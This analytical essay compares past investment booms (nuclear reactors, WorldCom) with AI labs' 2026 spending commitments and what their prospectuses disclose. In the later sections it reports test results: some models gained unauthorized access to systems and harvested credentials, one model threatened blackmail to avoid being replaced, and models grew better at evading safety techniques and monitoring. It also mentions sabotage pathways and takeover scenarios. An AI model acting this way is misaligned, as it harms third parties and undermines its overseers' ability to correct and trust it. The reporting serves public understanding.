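In December 1971 a licensing board ruled that it didn't know enough about emergency cooling to let a plant near New York City operate. The following month the AEC opened national hearings, which continued into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, questioned government and manufacturers' experts. Several researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the temporary cooling rules. To challenge the rules, outsiders needed access to documents and the right to question people who had seen the results, but not a test reactor of their own.

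At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened its temperature limit to 2,200°F. In December 1978 the Idaho test reactor finally simulated a major loss of coolant with nuclear fuel, and emergency cooling worked better than predicted. The AEC had been largely right about the equipment but had claimed more certainty than its evidence supported.

Three months later, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread a smaller leak and turned down the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held. The NRC then paid more attention to severe accidents and operator behavior, which the dispute over large pipe breaks had partly overshadowed.

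By then Congress had abolished the AEC. A 1974 law made one new agency responsible for promoting nuclear power and another, the NRC, responsible for regulating it. The NRC began work in January 1975. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some evidence that stricter regulation improved safety. Reactors that spent 10% longer under review for an operating license later had about 4% fewer reportable safety events per month. The study controls for many other differences between reactors, but a longer review could still reflect a more cautious owner. Because the finding is about the length of reviews, it is only indirect evidence for separating regulation from promotion.

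### Internet traffic and WorldCom

In the late 1990s, US telecom companies laid optical fiber across the country, much of it with borrowed money. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks at around $100 billion. Lenders and investors had to believe that customers would use all that capacity.

The most influential claim was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Executives at UUNET, a leading internet carrier that became part of the telecoms company WorldCom, spread it widely, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996. But in 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratory collected data from many networks and found that growth had slowed, with traffic roughly doubling every year.

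Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold.

Coffman and Odlyzko published their estimate years before the crash, but it had little effect. In May 2000 a UUNET executive was still predicting that traffic would grow at least a millionfold over the next five years. Carriers could not see their rivals' traffic, so a company with slower growth might conclude it was losing customers to WorldCom and build even more.

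WorldCom had also signed long leases on other companies' lines, committing to pay for capacity it turned out not to need. Investigators appointed by its board later found that canceling many of these leases would have cost almost as much as keeping them, so they were effectively take-or-pay commitments. When growth slowed, the payments threatened the profits that investors expected.

WorldCom's managers then began recording some of these payments as capital expenditure. A company that pays $1 billion to use other companies' lines should subtract the whole amount from that year's profit. If it treats the payment as an asset that will last ten years, it subtracts only $100 million a year.

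WorldCom's internal auditors discovered the entries in 2002. The company admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting in June and went bankrupt in July. The final total was about $11 billion. Unneeded capacity created the pressure, but WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, also had a personal motive. He had borrowed heavily against his own shares, so a fall in the share price could have ruined him.

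### Which came first, the claims or the money

Exaggerated forecasts helped raise money in all three industries. Railway promoters predicted too much traffic, reactor manufacturers set prices below their costs, and UUNET described growth that had already slowed. These claims came before the investment they attracted, so that investment can't have caused them, though earlier commitments may have contributed.

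After the money was committed, people also began to misreport or conceal results they already had. Hudson falsified accounts, the AEC withheld the failed cooling tests, and WorldCom disguised its line costs. These misstatements are easier to blame on the commitments than optimistic forecasts are, and they were more often deliberate. A promoter could sincerely expect heavy traffic in 1850, but Hudson knew he had invented his profits. The accident study is an exception to this sequence, because the AEC hid it before most companies had ordered reactors.

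If labs follow the same pattern, their contracts are more likely to affect their reports of current test results and finances than their predictions for 2030. However, it is harder to tell whether a lab's statement came before or after a commitment, because labs sign one contract after another, and a statement made after one can also be a sales pitch for the next.

Three cases can show that something happens but not how often. Historians study these booms partly because they produced scandals. An industry that borrowed heavily and reported its results honestly would attract less attention. Spending commitments were also never the only pressure behind the claims. In the nuclear boom, General Electric and Westinghouse were competing for customers, and the Atomic Energy Commission was carrying out national policy.

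### Where AI differs

AI labs have paying customers, so they can already measure demand for their products, and Anthropic has often had more demand than it could serve. Railway promoters had to guess how many people would use a line that didn't exist. This difference makes it less likely that the whole AI boom is based on imagined demand, but the next data center may still not be profitable. In the late 1840s, Britain's older railways kept earning well while the new lines built beside them made less money than their owners had hoped.

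AI chips also age much faster than railways or optical fiber. Cloud providers typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. After a crash, buyers of a bankrupt railway or fiber network could use it for decades, but idle chips soon lose much of their value. Overbuilding in AI would therefore leave less behind, although the buildings and power connections would outlast the chips. Even the railway bubble may not have been worth the money. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked historians of that bubble and found that they viewed it less favorably than popular accounts do.

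The short life of AI chips could both encourage and discourage exaggerated claims by labs. A lab that must replace its chips every few years has to keep persuading investors, which gives it more occasions to exaggerate. But investors also get more chances to compare its earlier promises with the results before they invest again.

Outsiders can test AI more easily than they could test a reactor. Anyone with an account can try a released model, and a researcher can repeat many of a lab's tests within days. But outsiders depend on the lab for access to unreleased models, much as critics of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) depended on its documents.

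AI labs differ most obviously from the earlier industries in publicizing the dangers of their own technology. Anthropic has called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, whereas General Electric probably would not have asked for a pause in reactor construction. The contrast with the AEC is weaker, because nuclear officials and companies often acknowledged in public that a catastrophe was possible, and the AEC published the frightening 1957 study. It concealed newer and more specific results that might have delayed particular plants or turned the public against them. A lab could likewise warn sincerely about future AI and still withhold an awkward test result for a model it wants to sell now.

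## What labs owe, and what their funding depends on

WorldCom's leases threatened the company only when its growth slowed. AI labs could face the same threat from their contracts, depending on when payments fall due, which contracts they can cancel and how much money they have coming in. Anthropic published most of these figures when it went public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mainly from leaked documents.

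### Anthropic's commitments

In the fall of 2026, journalists reported several totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend:

| Document | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft prospectus, September | $518 billion | Computing that Anthropic largely can't cancel |
| Prospectus, October 26 | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from its major partners |
| Prospectus, October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases |
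| Amendment, November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
| Amendment, November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

The September figure comes from Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that Anthropic left the space for its overall total blank in October, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves. That method misses some commitments. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the deal only in Akamai's own filings. Some of the later increase comes from new or larger contracts. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the first two filings.

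Even the November 2 total excluded another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But it also included money that Anthropic may never owe. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of it was for deals that were still cancelable or depended on a condition, such as the supplier finding financing. For instance, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda disappears if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Without the cancelable and conditional deals, the total was about $682 billion.

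A condition on the supplier's financing could help Anthropic in a slump, though it doesn't let Anthropic leave whenever it wants. Lenders would probably lend less in a slump, so some suppliers would fail to build, and Anthropic's obligations would shrink just as it needed less computing. In a boom, the same condition could leave Anthropic without capacity it had counted on.

The pressure on a lab now depends more on when its payments fall due than on their total. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion owed in the 12 months after September 2026, EconoTimes reports. Almost all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. That averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that.

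### Anthropic's revenue and cash

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes for the next 12 months. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that it will take in about $82 billion over those 12 months if its growth keeps slowing, and about $194 billion if it keeps growing at the third quarter's pace.

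Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its public share sale in November (Anthropic, 2026). Seven of its suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The combined $117.6 billion would cover the whole $70.7 billion even if the company had no revenue. Anthropic had raised a further $65 billion in May.

Anthropic's operations roughly break even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Without a $2 billion noncash charge for a program that matches employees' donations, the third quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion, but almost all of it arose outside its operations. Similarly, $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025 was an accounting charge.

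Under the theory of risk-shifting, in which owners gamble because lenders bear the losses, Anthropic should therefore feel little pressure from its contracts in the next year. The pressure could be much greater from late 2027. Revenue at its third-quarter level would fall well short of the average $117 billion a year that Anthropic has committed, even before payroll.

Anthropic can't rely on its existing contracts to prevent this. Kahn reports that at the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is about 1% of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The company is trying to get more commitments by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. So far, customers who are free to leave have increased their spending. Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which normally means that a group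 of existing customers now spends nine times what it spent a year earlier.

Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $2 billion, so strict enforcement could be expensive.

In the third quarter, Anthropic also used $5 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term ones. Computing cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic evidently had few idle chips, so unused capacity probably didn't speed up its releases in 2026. It plans to replace the short-term computing as its own long-term capacity becomes available. If demand then falls short, it can drop the short-term contracts first.

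Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expected growth to be worse only about one time in ten. A company that followed this rule would seldom be desperate for money. Outsiders would need Anthropic's internal forecasts to check whether the company has followed it.

### OpenAI's larger cash shortfall

*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development. Its revenue exceeded its target of $10 billion.

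OpenAI's computing plans have grown since then. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In a July presentation for a computing deal, it put the figure for 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the increase may be partly due to a change in definition, because the July figure covered "infrastructure" as well as computing.

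A spending plan is also different from an obligation. In July, The Information put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centers at more than $665 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). If that figure covers the same things as the spending plan, OpenAI could still decide not to spend about $190 billion of what it has planned.

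The July presentation also projected that from 2026 to 2030 OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in, down from about $305 billion in a May projection. The projected shortfall shrank even as computing plans grew because partners are paying for much of the construction. OpenAI will have to pay many of them back through rent.

This makes OpenAI more dependent on investors than Anthropic is. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In November it raised another $11 billion, with perhaps $9 billion to follow, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Together the two rounds would cover about half of the projected shortfall. OpenAI will have to persuade investors or lenders to provide most of the rest.

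In June OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market, but it now plans to do so sometime in 2027. Until then, its investors have to rely largely on figures that the public can't see.

OpenAI's experience also shows why a lab might hurry a release. Its president, Greg Brockman, said growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Later products also contributed, so the launch may not explain the whole recovery. Even a lab with no debts would want to repeat that success, but a lab with a large cash shortfall has more to lose from a late launch.

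### SpaceX, Google and Meta

SpaceX owns xAI, the lab behind the Grok chatbot, but its data centers also serve a rival lab, Anthropic. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for a data center in Memphis, although either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. A second agreement would bring the payments to about $3.1 billion a month.

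One unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. The amount matches Anthropic's short-term computing costs for the quarter, though neither company has connected the two figures. Anthropic could leave both agreements by the end of May 2027, after their initial periods end early that year.

SpaceX therefore gains from a competing lab's success, at least while that lab needs its computers. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still have the buildings and chips but would lose the rent, giving it a reason to promote Grok harder or find another tenant.

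Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising and other businesses. Google also sells computing to Anthropic and owns shares in it, so it can profit from AI even if customers prefer Claude to Google's own models. But the two companies' other businesses no longer cover the full cost of what they are building.

The table below compares each company's obligations with its yearly revenue. For Anthropic and SpaceX, yearly revenue is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. For OpenAI, it is reported annualized revenue at the end of September, and for Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, it is 2025 revenue.

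| Company | Future obligations | Yearly revenue | Obligations ÷ revenue | Cash position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | $68 billion | 13 | Received $117.6 billion in November, before fees |
| OpenAI | More than $665 billion | $50 billion | 13 | Expects a $278 billion shortfall over 2026–2030 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Not comparable, as it rents its own data centers to others | $58 billion | — | About a third of revenue comes from one customer |
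| Alphabet (Google) | More than $1 trillion | More than $400 billion | About 2.5 | Very profitable, but negative free cash flow last quarter |
| Meta | More than $800 billion | About $200 billion | About 4 | Very profitable, but negative free cash flow last quarter |

Anthropic and OpenAI have each signed contracts to pay about 13 times their current annual revenue. This ratio exaggerates the danger, because their revenue is growing much faster than Google's or Meta's and many of the payments are years away. Still, their commitments are so much larger relative to revenue than Google's and Meta's that the comparison is a useful test. If contracts distort what labs say, the distortion should be greater at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Google and Meta.

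### Money that depends on an event

Some investors promise a lab money but pay only if a specified event happens. Such a contract could give the lab a direct reason to exaggerate if the event is a technical achievement and the lab decides whether it has occurred.

OpenAI once had a contract close to this. Microsoft, its largest early investor, had rights to use OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so it could have kept valuable technology from Microsoft by declaring that it had.

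Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A verified declaration could still save OpenAI money, because it would then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 whatever the panel decided. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

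OpenAI never declared AGI under the old clause, though it had a financial reason to. This is some evidence against the suspicion that labs claim whatever pays best. However, a premature declaration would have started a dispute with the company that supplied most of OpenAI's computers.

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire describes the terms in Amazon's public filing. Amazon would pay $15 billion by the end of March. It can invest the other $35 billion whenever it likes, but two events would force it to:

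- OpenAI reaches a milestone that the companies blacked out of the public document. Amazon would then have five business days to pay.
- OpenAI files to sell shares to the public and notifies Amazon. Amazon would have to pay within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the prospectus became public, whichever was later.

Amazon's obligation ends if neither event happens by the end of 2028, or if the companies cancel a separate collaboration agreement, whose terms are secret.

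While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, citing three unnamed people involved in the talks. The final document confirms the first condition, but the blacked-out milestone could be AGI, a revenue target, or something else.

Asked about the deal on television, Altman said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone isn't AGI. But if we take his words literally, he denied only that reaching AGI would end the deal. He didn't say whether it would trigger a payment.

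Even if the milestone is AGI, the effect on OpenAI's claims would depend on who decides whether the company has reached it, which is also unknown. The other trigger, which is easier to assess, gives OpenAI a $35 billion incentive to go public by the end of 2028. Going public would expose its statements to securities law, which could make the company more careful about what it claims.

The original funding round also shows how a headline can overstate a lab's cash. OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion, which included all of Amazon's $50 billion, but nearly a third of the announced money was not yet due.

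Anthropic has conditional funding too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. The targets, which are blacked out, give Anthropic a reason to release products and sell more of them by certain dates, but boasting about its models would help meet them only if customers believed the boasts and paid.

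Amazon's funding for Anthropic depends on how much computing Amazon delivers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets delivery milestones, not when Anthropic makes claims about its models, and that expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing.

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of IOUs from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. Each IOU carries 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it while in breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. If it put off $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% or about $1.90 billion at 13%. The arrangement reduces the cash Anthropic needs now but increases what it must earn later.

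### What investors expect

Both independent labs have to grow very fast to satisfy their investors. In its July presentation, OpenAI projected that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. That requires growth of about 77% a year for four years, as fast as its annualized revenue grew in the year to September 2026. Fast-growing companies usually slow as they get larger, so the plan is ambitious even though OpenAI is on pace.

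The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that to justify its May valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, with 40–50% of it left after the direct costs of providing its services. If that share fell below 35%, PitchBook estimated, the company would be worth 70–81% less. Investors in November paid a price that valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so they presumably expect even more.

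Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Some investors had discussed valuing the company at around $2 trillion but were considering $1.5 trillion by early November. One shareholder suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion.

Anthropic itself told investors at a private meeting in October that its growth was rapid but slowing, and some of those present concluded that it would have to restrain its valuation target, as The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reports. Before the offering, the company put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. The figure it later filed with the regulator was slightly higher.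 Anthropic had a strong motive to exaggerate its revenue at that moment and didn't. But revenue is a poor test of the suspicion that it exaggerates to investors, because Anthropic knew it would have to publish the real number within weeks.

The wider market was falling at the time. AI shares dropped in early October after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed. In late October Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets were almost closed to companies that relied on AI data centers for revenue, though he competes with some of those companies and had an interest in saying so. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and what it would earn.

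Investors still wanted Anthropic's shares during the sell-off, even after the company admitted that its growth had slowed. Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The offering grew to 1.127 billion shares and raised a record sum. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the price was above the planned range.

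Anthropic's new shareholders can't easily remove its leaders. The founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the shares that suppliers bought in November have no votes unless the law requires them. But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money for the larger bills due from late 2027. Its suppliers also have mixed interests. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Amazon holds notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price. Amazon therefore gains when Anthropic's shares rise and when Anthropic rents more of its computers, so although it is one of the best-informed outsiders, it has little reason to question an optimistic forecast in public.

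## What labs tell investors about risk

Suppliers that profit from Anthropic's growth have little reason to question its optimism. US law gives buyers of its shares a reason to do so, because they can sue for their losses if the company's prospectus misled them. No rule as strict applies when a lab publishes an essay or a system card.

### Liability for a false prospectus

Section 11, titled *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code, covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Anyone who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, on the day it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that readers needed. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Anthropic's registration statement took effect on November 18, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

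The company is liable to buyers even for an honest mistake, while its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they checked the facts with reasonable care. Suppose Anthropic had left out a serious safety incident, and its shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $60 when the news came out. Each buyer could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion if the owners of all 1.127 billion shares sued. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

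Section 12 (*Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications* in the U.S. Code) also covers what sellers tell investors in person. A system card or blog post usually falls outside both sections. Investors can still sue for fraud over a statement in one of these documents, but they must prove that the lab knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If a safety tester sincerely underrates a danger, the lab could therefore be liable if the mistake appears in a prospectus, but probably not if it appears in a system card.

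The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the person suing can't prove that its executives knew the forecast was false. This protection doesn't cover a company's first public share offering. The law professor Amanda Rose told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that, in practice, this exception prevents nearly all public disclosure of managers' projections in such offerings.

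A prospectus is therefore good evidence of how a lab describes its present condition, but it is unlikely to contain bold predictions. Anthropic gained the legal protection for forecasts when it listed. If its forecasts grow bolder in 2027, the lower legal risk could explain the change just as well as its computing bills.

### How much a warning proves

Warnings help protect a company from lawsuits even in its initial public offering. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which courts protect a forecast if it came with enough cautionary language and the company did not intend to deceive. An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing and might defeat a lawsuit, so lawyers list dangers whether or not anyone at the company worries about them.

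The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of its candor. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, the section that lists what could go wrong, run to 69,800 words. Those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, run to 50,400 words, though few people expect a quantum computer to endanger humanity.

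Admissions about past events are more informative than warnings about possible ones. Warning that something might happen doesn't protect a company that knows it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had described misuse of user data as merely possible after learning of a real case.

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Mills reports. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also said people had already got around its safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

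Companies may get more freedom to leave such things out. In February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested protecting listed companies from lawsuits for not reporting how highly publicized events affected them (Corso, 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*). A well-known AI accident might qualify as such an event.

### Anthropic's warnings beside its other statements

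The most quoted warning, from Anthropic, is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack appropriate safeguards. Anthropic says that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others, but doesn't name them.

Anthropic's staff have been much blunter elsewhere than in the prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The State of AI reports that he put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.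 The prospectus passage indicates that some people at Anthropic are worried, but it does not include Amodei's estimate.

It isn't clear that Anthropic had to publish such an estimate, which is an opinion about all future AI. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact, though it can mislead readers if the company omits important facts about its basis. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle this risk. They handled it by reporting other people's concerns, which leaves a court little to test.

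The prospectus and the company's risk reports are also more consistent than they seem. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a news item on Webull, an investment platform. Misaligned models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. That rating covers the models Anthropic had at the time, while Amodei's estimate covers models that anyone builds later.

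The prospectus contains a similar warning about AI agents, which could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Amodei gave a timeframe for something like this in September, when he said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The prospectus gives no date, which fits the legal incentive to avoid forecasts in a first offering.

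Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims or behavior, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This admission casts doubt on the company's other safety claims. Anthropic also says that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail.

Anthropic's prospectus warns in general terms that its safeguards are incomplete, may be out of date and could fail. Its technical documents give details that an investor could use to judge how serious the problem is. In a test described in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model worked for a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of trials, though Anthropic had designed the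 test to leave it few other options. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Claude Mythos model, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

In its prospectus, Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". It warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or weaken the training of later models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic divided AI sabotage into eight pathways, including interference with research at other AI developers and with government decisions. A technical reader can check the report's argument for each pathway, whereas the prospectus passage describes only the harm to Anthropic.

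Anthropic is at least as direct with investors about chemical and biological weapons as it is in its technical documents. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with such weapons. In the prospectus, it says its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful assistance to people trying to develop them. The models had improved in the meantime, so the stronger wording doesn't show that the company had become more candid. But it does show that the company wasn't trying to hide every alarming ability from investors.

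Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the victims would bear most of the loss. In the 1960s, John Palfrey of the Atomic Energy Commission objected to a similar arrangement for nuclear reactors.

The political warnings concern events that had already cost Anthropic business. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". By June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August,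 but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Amodei explained the refusal in February by saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The prospectus describes the same dispute as a possible source of "significant reputational harm" and lost sales. Both descriptions can be true, but investors can learn only from Amodei's that Anthropic might refuse again.

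### How readers interpreted the filing

Nolan, writing in *Fortune*, called the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public, though she noted that Anthropic had been voicing such fears for years. Mills considered the filing unusually candid, partly because Anthropic concedes that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. The company also says that its success depends largely on having the best models, so it has told investors about the conflict of interest that critics suspect.

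Mowshowitz compared the filing with what people at Anthropic believe and thinks it plays down the danger. He points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary business problem. He also thinks the company understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The passages on extinction and the Pentagon support his view, but those on weapons and unauthorized access to other systems don't.

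Mowshowitz is more worried by the business plan. In his reading of the filing, Anthropic intends to use its models to build better models and expects rivals to beat it if it fails. He writes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt other measures to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. If his reading is right, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on a process it considers dangerous.

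Some critics think Anthropic broke a promise to investors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a December 2025 post on a forum about charity and global risks, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors the impression that it would not push the limits of AI and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic now says it depends on having the best models, which is hard to reconcile with such an assurance. But the post describes impressions from private conversations, which are much harder to check than a prospectus.

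Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic counts harm to the public only when the harm might cost the company money. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions "deskilling", the loss of ability that can follow when people let AI do their work. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to people other than investors.

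A prospectus is supposed to cover risks to investors, so these gaps don't show that Anthropic hid anything. Some of Chakravorti's examples also involve other organizations' systems, such as a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged people. But he identifies a real limit of securities law. If an AI system harmed millions of people without lowering Anthropic's share price, its shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

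Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a related criticism. She says Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse. If she is right, even a frank discussion of extinction risk could distract from the harm AI already does.

Investors have their own reasons to prefer mundane language about risk. They can estimate the cost of a delayed launch, but no share price could compensate them for human extinction. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, said he would treat "rogue AI" less as science fiction than as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust. Before the filing, he advised investors to look for safety incidents and for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases.

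Chakravorti also quotes a warning from Anthropic that people who sue the company could cite its public statements about AI's dangers, which helps explain the muted tone. A company with no computing contracts would have the same reason to write cautiously, so the softer wording is weak evidence that Anthropic's spending changed what it said.

### AI risks at SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Meta

Ortutay reports that SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, used only 38 of more than 250 pages (about 15%) to cover the risks of its whole business, including rockets and satellites. Anthropic used 93 of 335 pages (about 28%) to cover its risks.

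The larger technology companies describe AI's dangers more mildly in their annual reports, and none of the passages cited here mentions human extinction. Microsoft warned in 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed and their training data biased, which could damage its reputation or make it liable. Alphabet, Google's parent, wrote in its report for the same year that AI products could raise new ethical, technological and legal challenges. Meta's more recent reports list harmful content, misinformation, bias and discrimination, along with the possibility that its AI investments won't succeed.

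Yet senior people at some of these companies have expressed the same fear as Anthropic. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So the gap between what leaders say in public and what their company tells shareholders is wider at Google than at Anthropic.

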